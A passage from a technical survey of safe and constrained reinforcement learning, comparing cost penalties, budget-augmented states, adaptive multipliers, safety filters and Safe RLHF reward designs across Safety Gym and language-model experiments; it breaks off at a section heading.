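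In the lava grid world, when random actions replaced the agent's choices more often, the agent entered the lava more often, its value estimates fell, and the penalty grew. This feedback can also make the penalty keep growing. Suppose V_MAX is 10 and a robot sometimes skids into a state from which it can't avoid crashing on the next step. The value of that state approaches the penalty, which lowers V_MIN and so adds about another 10 to the penalty. The state's value then falls towards the larger penalty, and the cycle repeats for as long as the robot visits such states. Discounting doesn't stop the growth, because the crash comes on the next step. The recorded extremes never shrink, so a single wild estimate early in training also has a permanent effect.

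The 2023 theory covers only unsafe states that end the episode, and it treats them all as equally bad. Nangue Tasse and colleagues acknowledge that breaking a vase shouldn't count the same as hitting a child, and suggest weighting the penalty by severity. With a weight below 1, the guarantee would no longer hold for the milder harm. Rules that permit some cost need a different kind of penalty that takes effect when the total cost exceeds the budget.

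### Putting the budget in the state

An agent that can't see its running total has to treat an episode with plenty of budget left like one with none. In Sauté RL, the agent observes a variable z, which starts at the budget d and follows the rule

z_{t+1} = (z_t − c_t)/γ_c

where γ_c is the discount factor for costs. Sootla and colleagues set γ_c to 1 in all their experiments, so z is simply the remaining budget. The next value of z depends only on the present z, state and action. The enlarged problem is therefore still an ordinary MDP, and any standard algorithm can solve it.

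The reward is r while z is at least 0, and −n afterwards. (Sootla and colleagues write this as costs to minimise.) The agent can apply the test at every step because costs can't be negative, so a total that exceeds the budget stays above it. An episode therefore ends within budget only if it has been within budget throughout.

Sootla and colleagues prove that when n is infinite, the best policy for the enlarged problem is also the best among those that keep every episode within budget with probability 1, provided at least one such policy exists. Under this per-episode requirement, the delivery robot takes the detour on every trip.

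A real program needs a finite n, for which the proof shows only that the best achievable values approach those of the infinite problem as n grows, under fairly mild assumptions. For any particular n, the g/p calculation applies again, except that the agent receives a penalty of n at every remaining step. Without discounting, the total penalty for an overrun is 600n with 600 steps left but 2n with two steps left, so the deterrent is weakest at the end of the episode.

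Sootla and colleagues tested several values of n on a simulated double pendulum with a budget of 40 and a task signal between 0 and 1 per step. Raising n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of episodes far over budget. Raising it to 10,000 or 100,000 brought some of those episodes back, although the differences were not large. The researchers suspect numerical problems from mixing such different magnitudes. So in practice, a designer can't get closer to the infinite penalty just by raising n.

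They also tried hiding z from the agent. On the double pendulum, the agent then left part of its budget unused and did much worse at the task. On a simpler pendulum that always started from nearly the same position, hiding z did little harm, because the agent had used about the same amount of its budget by the same point in every episode.

Because the budget is the starting value of z, a designer can change it after training. Sootla and colleagues trained policies on random budgets between 5 and 100. These policies kept to budgets of 40 and 80 better than policies trained only on a budget of 60. The method doesn't prevent overruns during training, and each additional budget would add another variable for the agent to learn about.

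### After the budget is gone

Suppose a robot with a budget of 25 violations commits its 26th with 600 steps left. Under Sauté RL, it receives −n instead of the task reward at each of those steps. Its remaining reward is −600n whether it commits no more violations or commits one at every step and finishes with 626. Since nothing it does before the episode ends can change its score, it has no reason to leave the hazard.

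This only matters if a robot exceeds its budget, which a gust of wind or a bad estimate can cause. It also affects learning, because an agent is often over budget early in training and can't tell from the reward which overruns are worse.

In *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively*, Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2024) keep the running total in the state but make the penalty depend on the amount of cost. There is no penalty while the agent is within budget. At the step that takes it over, the penalty is λ times the entire cost since the start of the episode, and each further unit of cost adds λ. The total penalty for an episode with cost C is therefore λC if C exceeds the budget d, and zero otherwise. A variant penalizes only the excess, so the total for an over-budget episode is λ(C − d).

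The table compares the penalties when the robot has 600 steps left and n and λ are both 1, leaving out discounting and task reward.

| Violations in the episode | Sauté RL | Whole cost charged | Only the excess charged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 26 | −600 | −26 | −1 |
| 100 | −600 | −100 | −75 |
| 626 | −600 | −626 | −601 |

With either of Jiang and colleagues' penalties, the robot loses 1 for every further violation, so it has a reason to leave the hazard. Subtracting the whole cost also makes the penalty for the first violation over the budget 26 times as large as the penalty for the next one.

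### What charging the whole cost guarantees

Jiang and colleagues prove that a large enough λ keeps the average cost within the budget. It is enough that

λ ≥ (R_free − R_strict)/φ

R_free is the best return with no limit, and R_strict is the best return when every episode must stay within budget. Each policy has a sum of costs over its within-budget episodes, weighted by their probabilities, and φ is the budget minus the largest such sum any policy can reach. For the delivery robot, the only route within budget has zero cost, so φ is 1 and the bound is about 1.8, though a λ just above 0.61 would be enough to send the robot around the zone.

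If some policy can spend exactly its budget in every episode, φ is 0 and the bound is infinite, so the theorem doesn't give the designer a usable number. This would happen in the delivery robot example if there were a third route with a single step in the hazard zone. It also happens in any task where the agent can safely use up its last unit of budget and then stop, which is what a well-trained agent with a visible budget should learn to do.

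A policy can also keep its average cost within the budget without being the best policy that does so. Jiang and colleagues give an example with three paths and a budget of 4. Two of the paths earn 8 and cost 5, and the third earns 3 and costs 3. To stay random, the policy must choose each path with a probability of at least 0.1. A standard penalty on all cost makes the agent prefer the third path only when λ exceeds 2.5. If the penalty applies only to over-budget episodes, λ needs to exceed just 1, because the third path incurs no penalty. This supports their claim that the new penalty meets the limit with a smaller λ.

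Either way, the agent takes the low-cost path 80% of the time and earns 4 on average. Its average cost is 3.4, although the paper reports 3.8. The best policy with an average cost of 4 takes the low-cost path half the time and earns 5.5. Neither penalty produces this policy, for the same reason as in the earlier counterexamples. With Sauté RL's strict version, the agent always takes the low-cost path and earns 3.

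As λ goes to infinity, the requirement becomes the per-episode one. For the variant that penalizes only the excess, Jiang and colleagues prove that, for every λ, the best policy also solves a constrained problem with a limit on the expected excess, the average amount by which episodes exceed the budget. This limit is at most (R_free − R_strict)/λ, so for the delivery robot, a λ of about 18 is enough to keep the expected excess to 0.1 violations per trip.

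Their training procedure starts from a chosen λ and cuts it by 5% whenever none of the recent episodes went over budget, to stop the policy from becoming too cautious. This rule does not keep λ above the bound the theorems require. The procedure also divides each penalty by γᵗ so that a late overrun counts as much as an early one. With γ = 0.99, this multiplies a penalty at step 500 by about 150, so the critic has to learn a much wider range of values.

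### Limiting the excess directly

Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026), in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, criticise both methods. Like Jiang and colleagues, they object that Sauté RL's flat penalty treats all overruns as equally bad, so the agent may learn little from them. They prefer a penalty that grows with the cost, but point out that penalising all the past cost in one step creates a jump at the budget that the critic has to approximate. Jiang and colleagues' variant avoids this jump because its penalty starts from zero at the budget.

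Their other objection applies to every version. When a designer subtracts the penalty from the reward, a single critic learns to predict the mixture, so what it has learned becomes out of date if the designer later changes λ.

Their alternative, utility-constrained policies (UCP), keeps reward and cost separate and gives each its own critic. The cost critic predicts a distribution of future costs instead of an average. To update the policy, the algorithm uses that distribution to calculate the expected excess, multiplies it by λ, and subtracts the result from the expected return. Changing λ therefore affects the policy update but not either critic's prediction target.

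Predicting the distribution matters because the average can be within budget even when some outcomes exceed it. Suppose a robot has incurred a cost of 20 against a budget of 25, and the cost still to come is 2 with probability 0.9 and 15 with probability 0.1. The expected total is 23.3, which satisfies a limit on the average. But the robot has a one in ten chance of exceeding its budget by 10, so the expected excess is 1, and UCP applies a penalty of λ.

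Showing the agent its running total doesn't by itself keep it within its budget. Moghimi and Ávila Pires describe an agent that can either collect 1 and continue, or stop, and whose total must be at most 1. If the limit applies to the average and the agent can't see its total, its best policy is to continue with probability 1/(1 + γ), or about one half. It then stops with nothing about half the time and goes over the limit about a quarter of the time. An agent that sees its total can collect 1 and stop every time. But under a limit on the average, the random policy is still just as good, whereas a limit on the excess over 1 rules it out.

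UCP requires the expected excess to be zero. Because the excess can't be negative, an agent that met this constraint exactly would, with probability one, stay within budget in every episode. It also means that an ordinary multiplier could rise but never fall. UCP therefore allows a small tolerance. When costs come in whole units, the share of episodes over budget can't exceed the expected excess, so an agent that met a tolerance of 0.01 would go over budget in at most 1 in 100 episodes.

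As in Sauté RL, the agent receives its budget as an input, and UCP trains it on random budgets, each with its own λ. Moghimi and Ávila Pires extended UCP to several kinds of cost, with a separate running total, critic and multiplier for each. They name the lack of theoretical analysis as a key limitation. An earlier result covers the policy update for a fixed λ if the running total is discounted, but they use an undiscounted total because it performed better. They also have no proof that the whole procedure reaches the best policy.

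In a simulated driving task with a budget of 25, UCP went over budget in 9.4% of episodes, while a version that limited only the average did so in 36.4%. The expected excess, calculated from the reported figures, was about 0.6 violations per episode for UCP and 7.6 for the other version. Training a policy for that budget alone reduced overruns to 0.7% of episodes, with some loss of return. All three policies met the average requirement, but none stayed within budget in every episode. An engineer who needs that would still have to add a separate safeguard, such as a controller that stops the vehicle before the budget runs out.

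## Experiments in simulated robot tasks

Most published scores for penalties, multipliers and cost-modulated rewards come from Safety Gym and its successor, Safety Gymnasium, where a simulated robot must complete a task while avoiding hazards. Research groups use different robots, cost budgets and training lengths, so their scores are rarely comparable.

### Safety Gym and the budget of 25

Safety Gym, which Ray and colleagues released in 2019, has three robots. Point has one motor for turning and one for driving, Car has two driven wheels and a third that rolls freely, and Doggo has four legs with three controls each. In the Goal task the robot travels to a marked area, in Button it presses a button, and in Push it moves a box to a target. The second difficulty level adds hazards and obstacles, so "PointGoal2" means the Point robot doing Goal at that level.

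The robot earns reward for progress and incurs a cost of 1 on each step with a violation. Hazards include patches of floor that it can drive across and solid pillars that it can hit. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and Ray and colleagues recommend a cost budget of 25 per episode, so the robot may spend about 2.5% of its time in violation.

The two main measures are the average reward and the average cost per episode. Ray and colleagues also track the cost rate, which is the total cost since the start of training divided by the number of steps. It matters because two agents can finish with the same average cost even though one committed far more violations during training. None of the three measures shows how bad the worst episodes are.

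Ray and colleagues compared unconstrained agents, agents with an adaptive multiplier, and agents trained with Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), an older and more elaborate method. According to *CSPO*, the simpler methods did as well as CPO or better.

### How CPO updates a policy

A multiplier reacts after the policy has gone over budget, whereas CPO tries to choose each update so that the next policy stays within it. Van Havermaet, Khaluf and Simoens (2021), in *No More Hand-Tuning Rewards*, set out the steps. From the current policy's data, CPO estimates how fast the return and the cost change with the policy's parameters, and treats both as straight lines. It then looks for the change Δ that solves

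maximise g·Δ, subject to J_c + g_c·Δ ≤ d and ½ΔᵀHΔ ≤ κ

where g and g_c are the slopes of return and cost. The second condition, the trust region, caps how far the policy may move in one update, because the straight lines hold only nearby. Suppose the cost is 30, the budget is 25, and the cost falls by 2 for each unit of Δ. The policy would have to move 2.5 units to get within budget. If the trust region allows only 1, no permitted update is good enough, so CPO ignores the reward and takes the full unit in the direction that lowers cost fastest, to about 28. Finally, it shortens the step if fresh estimates disagree with the prediction. Errors in the straight lines or in the samples can still leave the policy over budget.

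CPO also can't correct for a badly chosen penalty that the designer leaves in the reward. Van Havermaet and colleagues show this with a small grid in which every move earns −1 and some tiles can end the trip in an unsafe state. Three routes meet the safety limit, which is very loose. Based on the returns they report, the shortest route ends unsafely 87.5% of the time, the middle one 10% of the time, and the longest never.

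| Reward for ending unsafely | Shortest route | Middle route | Longest route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | −3.8 | −8 |
| −10 | −11.75 | −4.8 | −8 |
| −100 | −90.5 | −13.8 | −8 |

Van Havermaet and colleagues consider the middle route the right one, but the agent chooses it only in the second row. When the reward for a crash is 0, crashing early spares the agent further moves at −1 each, so the constrained agent takes as much risk as the limit allows. The crash reward doesn't need very careful tuning in this example, since any value between about −1 and −42 would make the middle route best. Van Havermaet and colleagues propose leaving unsafe rewards out of the policy update altogether.

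### SMPO's results

Zhang and Guo tested SMPO, which multiplies the reward by a weight that falls as past and predicted cost rise, on PointGoal1, PointButton1, PointPush1, PointGoal2, CarGoal1 and CarGoal2. Each agent trained for 10 million steps, or about 10,000 full episodes, and they repeated every experiment three times. SMPO had four rivals:

- PPO, the algorithm SMPO builds on, with no safety signal at all
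- PPO-Lagrangian, which adds an adaptive multiplier to PPO
- CPO
- Constraints Penalized Q-learning (CPQ), which stops updating its value estimates in situations that look unsafe

SMPO, PPO-Lagrangian and CPQ all ended with costs near the budget of 25, and SMPO earned more reward than the other two on every task. PPO and CPO went well over budget on every task. PPO earned more than SMPO on PointGoal1 and PointButton1, and CPO earned more on PointGoal1 and PointPush1. On PointGoal2 and CarGoal2, CPO earned about the same reward as SMPO, but its cost was much higher.

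SMPO's lead over PPO-Lagrangian matters most, because both agents start from PPO and face the same budget. SMPO leads on all six tasks, which is some evidence that it is the better method. But Zhang and Guo give the results only as curves, with no table of final scores, so a reader can't tell how large the lead is or whether SMPO's average cost finished at 24 or 26. Three runs are also very few. If two methods were equally good, all three runs of the first would beat all three runs of the second one time in 20.

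The choice of baselines weakens the comparison further. CPQ was designed for offline learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded data. Zhang and Guo had to modify it to learn from live experience, which may explain its poor results. PPO seems to have trained badly on PointPush1, since it earned no more reward than SMPO there even though it was free to ignore the cost. Differences between agents in these tests therefore partly reflect how well each one happened to learn the task.

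CPO's results also vary from test to test. On PointGoal1, it went far over budget in Zhang and Guo's experiments, but its cost averaged 19 in Tetteh and Fleming's three runs.

The most serious omission is a baseline with a fixed penalty. SMPO is meant to spare the designer from choosing λ, so the natural test is to compare it with PPO trained on r − λc for several values of λ. Zhang and Guo don't make that comparison. They also don't test RCPO, the penalised-reward method they criticise at most length. Their results therefore can't show whether SMPO's elaborate weight does better than a simple, briefly tuned penalty.

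### Ablations and the choice of b

In an ablation, researchers remove one part of a method to see what it contributes. Zhang and Guo did this for three parts, one at a time, on the PointGoal1 and PointGoal2 tasks.

Without the second term of the policy gradient, which accounts for the policy's influence on its own forecast, reward rose much more slowly and varied more between runs. Without the loose starting budget, the agent earned much less reward early in training on PointGoal1. On PointGoal2, the same change made reward lower and more variable, which supports the concern that an agent under a tight limit may never learn the task. Removing the regulariser, which shrinks the critic's forecasts, made costs settle more slowly on PointGoal1 and vary more between runs on both tasks.

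All three parts seem to help with reward more than with safety, but none of the ablations removes the forecast. Testing an agent whose weight depended only on past cost would show whether forecasting is useful when the regulariser shrinks the forecasts so much.

They also trained agents with b = 2, 3 and 4, where b sets how steeply the weight falls near the budget. Agents trained with larger values stayed within the limit better but earned slightly less reward, and the researchers chose 3 as a good compromise. In a fixed penalty, λ controls the same kind of trade-off. Changing b from 2 to 4 appears to do less harm, though, than a badly chosen λ did in the torque experiments with RCPO.

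### Swinging multipliers and the PID remedy

An adaptive multiplier oscillates because it adjusts late, a delay that *CSPO* calls dual lag. The policy has already committed many violations by the time the multiplier is high enough. The multiplier then stays high after the policy has become safe, so the agent gives up reward unnecessarily.

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel proposed the PID controller as a remedy in 2020. *CSPO*, a 2026 machine-learning conference paper, has the most useful table of scores in this literature because it compares a dozen methods, including a PID agent, all trained with the same software library, a budget of 25 and five runs each. The tasks come from Safety Gymnasium. Some are the familiar navigation tasks, and in others a robot has to run forward without going too fast. Each score below is the mean of the middle half of the results from the last 100 rounds of training.

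| Task | PPO-Lagrangian | PID multiplier | CPO | CSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 21.8 at cost 22.0 | 6.4 at 25.1 | 22.6 at 26.9 | 23.8 at 23.7 |
| PointButton | 9.1 at 24.1 | 1.4 at 24.0 | 7.0 at 25.0 | 10.2 at 24.4 |
| CarGoal | 27.7 at 26.8 | 6.2 at 24.6 | 26.7 at 27.4 | 27.1 at 24.0 |
| CarButton | 0.5 at 25.8 | −1.4 at 32.7 | 0.9 at 33.3 | 0.7 at 23.4 |
| Ant (running) | 3,134 at 24.3 | 3,190 at 25.3 | 3,056 at 19.6 | 3,232 at 24.5 |
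| Hopper (running) | 607 at 22.6 | 1,579 at 21.4 | 1,639 at 28.1 | 1,692 at 7.1 |

On the running tasks, the PID multiplier works as intended. Its final costs vary less between runs than PPO-Lagrangian's (±0.4 against ±1.7 on Ant, and ±2.3 against ±7.1 on Hopper), and it earns more reward. On the navigation tasks, it earns less than a third of PPO-Lagrangian's reward, and on CarButton it also goes well over the cost budget. A PID controller has three gains to set, while the plain update has one step size, and gains that suit a running robot may not suit one that steers around hazards. The table can't confirm that explanation, but it suggests that the controller can't be expected to work on a new task without tuning.

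### Correcting the policy at the boundary

CSPO keeps the ordinary multiplier and adds a second charge that applies only while the agent is over budget. The effective multiplier is

λ + α × (excess cost)/(squared length of the cost gradient)

The gradient's length measures how sharply the cost responds to a change in the policy. With λ at 0.5, α at 0.3 and an excess of 10, a gradient of length 2 adds 0.75 to λ, which makes the effective multiplier 1.25. A gradient of length 10 adds only 0.03. The addition is larger where the cost is flat because the policy has to change more to reduce it. Where the cost is steep, a small change is enough, and a large addition would push the cost far below the budget and start another oscillation.

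The extra penalty applies in the same round as the violation, before λ has had time to rise. It drops to zero once the policy is within the cost limit, so it doesn't change the solution of the constrained problem. SMPO's weight, by contrast, reduces the reward even when the agent is safely below the limit. On three running tasks, the agent took an average of 2.3 to 4.2 rounds to get back within the limit where the cost was flat, and 5.3 to 7.5 where it was steep.

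CSPO earns the highest reward among the methods within budget on all four navigation tasks, though often by a small margin. On PointGoal it scores 23.8 ± 0.8, compared with 23.1 ± 0.4 for an earlier method that adds a quadratic penalty to a multiplier. On CarGoal, PPO-Lagrangian earns more than CSPO but averages 26.8 violations, which exceeds the budget of 25. *CSPO* also states that the method consistently achieves the best returns on running tasks, but its results table contradicts this for HalfCheetah, where CSPO earns 2,008 and at least four other methods within budget earn more, up to 2,871.

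The designer has to choose α. *CSPO* used 0.85 for running and 0.3 for navigation, and it suggests setting α automatically from the size of the excess when no good value is known. The correction also depends on an accurate cost gradient, which may be hard to estimate if violations are rare.

### A reward for staying below the budget

Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, start from the complaint that most penalties do nothing until the policy has already gone over budget. Their method, Incrementally Penalized PPO (IP3O), pays the agent a small bonus for being under budget. If x is the average cost minus the budget, the penalty is 20 times

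x if x ≥ 0, and α(e^(x/α) − 1) if x < 0

The bonus grows as the policy moves below the budget, then levels off, so the agent gains almost nothing from further caution. The constant α sets how far below the budget the bonus still has an effect. When the policy is one violation below the budget, the slope is 37% of its full value with α = 1, 14% with α = 0.5, and less than a hundredth of a percent with α = 0.1.

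Hazra and colleagues state a theorem that the penalised problem has the same solutions as the constrained one if the factor, here 20, is at least as large as the best multiplier. That can't be right when the factor is larger than the multiplier, because the bonus still outweighs the reward at the budget and pushes the policy's cost below the budget. If one more unit of cost at the budget would improve the reward part of the objective by 1, the policy would settle α × ln 20 below the budget, which is 3 violations with α = 1 and 0.3 with α = 0.1. They concede in their supplement that the penalty still changes the policy inside the budget and so limits the reward.

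A designer may want such a margin if it is wide enough. In the Goal and Button tasks of Safety Gymnasium, with a budget of 25 and α = 0.1, IP3O earned good rewards but frequently exceeded the limit. A margin of 0.3 violations is too narrow to absorb the ordinary variation between rounds. On the running tasks with α = 0.5, and on another set of simulated tasks with α = 1, IP3O had the lowest violations overall of the methods compared. In tests of different α values on two running robots, IP3O earned more reward but often broke the limit at 0.1, kept to the limit best at 0.5, and showed no clear improvement at higher values.

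All of these results are curves from 2.5 million training steps, a quarter as many as Zhang and Guo used. They support starting the penalty early, but the designer still has to choose how much reward to give up for safety.

### Why agents still violate a budget of zero

*AutoCost* (He, Zhao and Liu, 2023) found that an adaptive multiplier doesn't eliminate violations when the budget is zero, even though the multiplier never falls in that case. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian both brought the average cost down to 0.5 when the budget was 0.5, but with a budget of 0, both kept committing violations after training had settled.

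They first tried to correct this with budgets of −0.1 and −1, which no policy can meet because cost can't be negative. CPO was therefore stuck permanently in the emergency step in which it ignores reward. It committed almost no violations at −0.1 and none at −1, but lost much of its reward. PPO-Lagrangian behaved much as it had with a budget of 0.

He et al. also suspected the cost signal. An agent that passes a centimetre from a hazard gets the same cost, 0, as one that stays a metre away, so it has no warning until it crosses the edge. They replaced this signal with a denser one that adds a cost for every step that brings the agent closer to the nearest hazard. The effect depended on the algorithm. PPO-Lagrangian came close to zero violations and still did its task well, while CPO reached zero quickly but lost reward.

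Since they found no hand-made cost that worked for both, they searched for one automatically. AutoCost adds an extra cost to the original, computed by a tiny neural network with 41 parameters that sees only the robot's hazard sensors. The search works like breeding:

1. Create 50 random networks.
2. Train a CPO agent and a PPO-Lagrangian agent with each network's extra cost.
3. Keep the 10% of networks whose agents commit the fewest real violations. If more than 10% reach zero, keep those with the highest reward.
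4. Alter the survivors at random to make the next generation, and repeat.

The winning network puts a cost on the area just outside each hazard, which acts as a safety margin. The agents never reduced the combined cost to zero, but they incurred the remaining cost in the margin and stayed out of the hazard itself. Over five runs per task, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian both reached zero violations with the Point and Car robots, including on tasks and obstacles that the search had not used. With Doggo, only PPO-Lagrangian learned anything worthwhile, and it also reached zero violations.

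In the abstract, He and colleagues describe the reward as comparable with the baselines', but in the text they acknowledge that the extra cost lowered it for both algorithms. A hand-made margin three times the size of the hazard also reached zero violations, but with considerably less reward. AutoCost adds a search to that simple idea, and the search takes a lot of computation. Each generation takes 100 training runs, so the seven generations they show would take about 700.

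"Zero violation" describes only the finished policies. The agents committed violations while they learned, and so did the agents in the search. Costs were also low in these tasks. He and colleagues plot cost per episode on scales that end between 4 and 10, even for unconstrained PPO, so a budget of 25 would probably have had no effect on any of these agents.

### Filtering actions instead of changing the reward

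Every method so far combines safety and task reward in the same policy update, where they can conflict. With a safety filter, the policy learns from the task reward alone, and a separate program checks each action before the robot carries it out and replaces any that would lead to harm.

Engineers have often suspected that filters hold back learning. In a 2026 conference paper, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that a perfect filter doesn't. They consider problems with forbidden states, and their safe set is what Massiani and colleagues call the viability kernel, the states from which an agent can avoid failure forever. A perfect filter replaces an action if it could take the agent out of the safe set, and leaves every other action alone. If the agent starts in the safe set and trains with such a filter:

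- it never enters a forbidden state, even during training;
- any algorithm that converges on ordinary problems with bounded rewards still converges;
- a policy that is within ε of the best in the filtered environment is also, when it runs through the same filter, within ε of the best safe policy in the original one.

The best return with the filter on equals the best return of any safe policy. A filtered policy takes only safe actions, so it can't earn more than the best safe policy. The best safe policy never triggers the filter, so it earns just as much with the filter on. If the delivery robot must never enter the hazard zone, a filter blocks it at the edge, and an ordinary learning algorithm finds the detour because the shortcut is no longer available.

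An imperfect filter can block too little, which lets the agent come to harm, or too much, which may rule out the best safe policy. A perfect filter must account for when a fast-moving robot has to begin braking, and a map of the hazards isn't enough to determine that. Exact methods for computing the safe set work only up to about six continuous state dimensions, while observations in Safety Gymnasium contain more than 40 numbers.

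Oh and colleagues therefore trained approximate filters and tested them with the Car robot. In their Goal task, the robot drove to a fixed goal past four fixed pillars, and in Circle it drove laps as fast as possible inside a square wall. One filter used a learned estimate of whether an action was safe. The other simulated the action followed by a learned emergency manoeuvre, and allowed the action only if the robot could come to a safe stop. They trained the task policy with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that reuses old data.

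Over five runs, the agent with the simulating filter committed no violations during training on either task. The agent with the learned estimate committed some, though fewer than CPO or an unfiltered SAC agent whose episodes ended at the first violation. Both filtered agents earned at least as much reward as these two baselines, and on Circle the simulating filter led to faster learning and a higher final reward. The Circle result is plausible because an unfiltered agent running fast laps near a wall has many chances to crash.

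The result is impressive, but the obstacles stood still, and the simulating filter needs a simulator that it can run ahead at every step, which a designer may not have for a real machine. The figure of zero covers only the training of the task policy, not the earlier training that produced the emergency manoeuvre. CPO trains under a cost budget, and Oh and colleagues ran the released version unchanged, so its budget may have allowed some of its violations.

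### Learning the filter

*FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses no simulator at run time. Its safety critic predicts the worst harm that will follow an action, whereas SMPO's critic predicts the sum of future costs. A second network then adjusts each action as little as possible while keeping the predicted harm below zero. If no action can do that, the network looks for the least harmful one.

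The FAITH paper includes comparisons missing from SMPO's tests, with baselines such as PPO with a fixed penalty and a method with multipliers. On Car-Circle, a Safety Gym task, FAITH was safe in every test episode across three runs, with an average return of 19.2, while every other method committed violations. The researchers tested the safest of three late checkpoints for each method, which makes all the methods look safer. On a simpler task, where a vehicle on a line must brake in time, the fixed penalties traded safety against return. But when the starting point made a violation unavoidable, a penalty of 100 limited the harm as effectively as FAITH did.

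The ablations on Car-Circle support the advice to train with the filter on. A policy trained without the filter and given it only afterwards earned a reward of just 9.0. The ablations also show that the method still needs a penalty weight, because someone has to choose how the filter trades off keeping its adjustments small against reducing predicted harm.

| Weight on predicted harm | Safe episodes | Return |
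|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the chosen value | 95.3% | 19.0 |
| Half | 99.5% | 18.5 |
| Chosen value | 100% | 19.2 |
| Double | 100% | 17.9 |

Return hardly changes when this weight varies over an eightfold range, so it needs less careful tuning than most penalties in a reward. On the braking problem, however, setting it to a quarter of the chosen value left almost no safe episodes.

FAITH also worked on a simulated 29-joint humanoid that had to walk without touching protected areas. The robot stayed safe in 99.95% of episodes, compared with 80.4% without a filter, and kept 97% of the return. When the simulation also pushed the robot, it stayed safe in 85.5% of episodes, compared with 84.5% for the best version of a simpler filter, which earned a much higher return. That gap is about 38 episodes out of 4,096 and could be chance. Zhang and colleagues state that the learned filter has no formal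 guarantee, because it only approximates the perfect filter in the theorem. It also learns partly from stored violations, so training still involves some harm.

In 2026, Nangue Tasse and colleagues reported that their learned penalty produced safe policies in high-dimensional control tasks, but their abstract gives no scores to compare with these.

The four PointGoal rows in the table below come from the same test, so their figures are comparable. The other rows give return only relative to competing methods in their own tests.

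| Method and task | Requirement | Violations in training | Final cost per episode | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian, PointGoal | Average of at most 25 | Allowed | 22.0 | 21.8 |
| PID multiplier, PointGoal | Average of at most 25 | Allowed | 25.1 | 6.4 |
| CPO, PointGoal | Average of at most 25 | Allowed | 26.9 | 22.6 |
| CSPO, PointGoal | Average of at most 25 | Allowed | 23.7 | 23.8 |
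| SMPO, six tasks | Average of at most 25, after a looser start | Allowed | Close to 25 | Above PPO-Lagrangian |
| PPO-Lagrangian with AutoCost, Goal | Average of 0 | Some | 0 | Below PPO-Lagrangian alone |
| Simulating filter, Goal | No violation at any time | None | 0 | At least equal to unfiltered SAC |
| FAITH, Car-Circle | No violation in use | Some | 0 | No rival met the requirement |

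## Experiments with language models and vision-language-action models

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so reinforcement learning can treat it as a policy. The prompt and the text so far are the state, and the next token is the action. The reward usually arrives once, when the answer is complete. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), it comes from another network, the reward model, which learns from people's choices between pairs of answers. The reward model gives each answer a score R, and the gap between two scores predicts how often people will prefer answer A to answer B:

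P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + e^(−(R_A − R_B)))

If A leads by one point, people should choose it about 73% of the time. Developers usually also subtract a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

A model trained only to be helpful may give full instructions for a crime. Developers therefore train a separate network to score safety, and must then combine that score with the one for helpfulness. Each episode is a single answer, so running totals and forecasts of cost matter less than in Safety Gym. But prompts vary widely, so a rule that works for questions about explosives may worsen answers to questions about baking.

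### A switch and a moving price

Meta's Llama 2 chat models, released in 2023, used a switch. With a helpfulness score R_h and a safety score R_s, both between 0 and 1, the reward was

R = R_s if the prompt had a safety tag or R_s < 0.15, and R = R_h otherwise

This resembles the replacement rule from the robot examples, but the reward is replaced with the safety score rather than a large penalty. A flagged answer can therefore earn more than an acceptable one. On an untagged prompt, for example, an answer with a safety score of 0.14 earns 0.14, while a safe but useless answer with a helpfulness score of 0.05 earns 0.05. Meta rescaled the rewards afterwards, which doesn't change their order. On tagged prompts, helpfulness doesn't count, so a refusal earns as much as a useful answer that is equally safe.

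*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) used both the reward score and the cost score for every answer. Crowdworkers checked each answer against 14 categories of harm, then ranked pairs of answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They agreed on 69% of the helpfulness rankings and 67% of the harmlessness rankings, compared with 62% when they had to give a single overall preference.

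The helpfulness rankings train a reward model, and the harmlessness rankings train a cost model. Rankings alone can't fix the score at which harm begins, because adding 5 to every score leaves the gaps between them the same. Dai and colleagues therefore also train the cost model to give harmful answers positive scores and harmless ones negative scores. This makes zero the boundary between harmless and harmful answers, which is needed to set the multiplier λ.

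Ideally, every answer in Safe RLHF would have a cost of at most zero, but the method limits the average cost instead because reinforcement learning can't easily enforce the stricter rule. Since costs here can be negative, very safe answers can compensate for harmful ones, as safe starts did in Szepesvári's two-state example. Nine cooking answers at −2 and one dangerous answer at +15 average −0.3, which is within a limit of zero. The designer can add an offset to require a lower average, but safe answers can still compensate for harmful ones.

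After three rounds of training, each with new prompts and new scoring models, the share of answers to the evaluation prompts that humans labeled harmful fell from 53.1% to 2.5%. Human raters also found the final model more helpful than the original, the 7-billion-parameter Alpaca.

Dai and colleagues also ran the comparison missing from SMPO's tests. They trained models on R − νC, where C is the cost model's score, with seven fixed weights ν from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less, or 5 or more, improved one quality at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better but still fell short of the adaptive multiplier on both. GPT-4 judged each model's answers against Alpaca's, and the test covered only the first round of training on one small model. The results are reasonable evidence for adapting λ, though a finer search between 0.5 and 5 might have narrowed the gap.

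### Later versions of the recipe

Nothing has clearly replaced Safe RLHF. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends it to models that also take images. It divides the combined training signal by 1 + λ, so raising the multiplier λ shifts weight from reward to cost without making the updates larger. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues that Safe RLHF doesn't formally guarantee that the trained model will meet its cost limit, and instead requires the limit to hold with high probability. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) goes back to a fixed penalty.

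*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model's weights unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model generates text, so a developer can adjust the trade-off without retraining. The methods in this section address different problems and have not been ranked on a common test.

The underlying training algorithm has changed more. Safe RLHF used PPO, which needs a critic to predict how well an answer will score. Many developers now use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which has no critic.

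### Grading answers against one another

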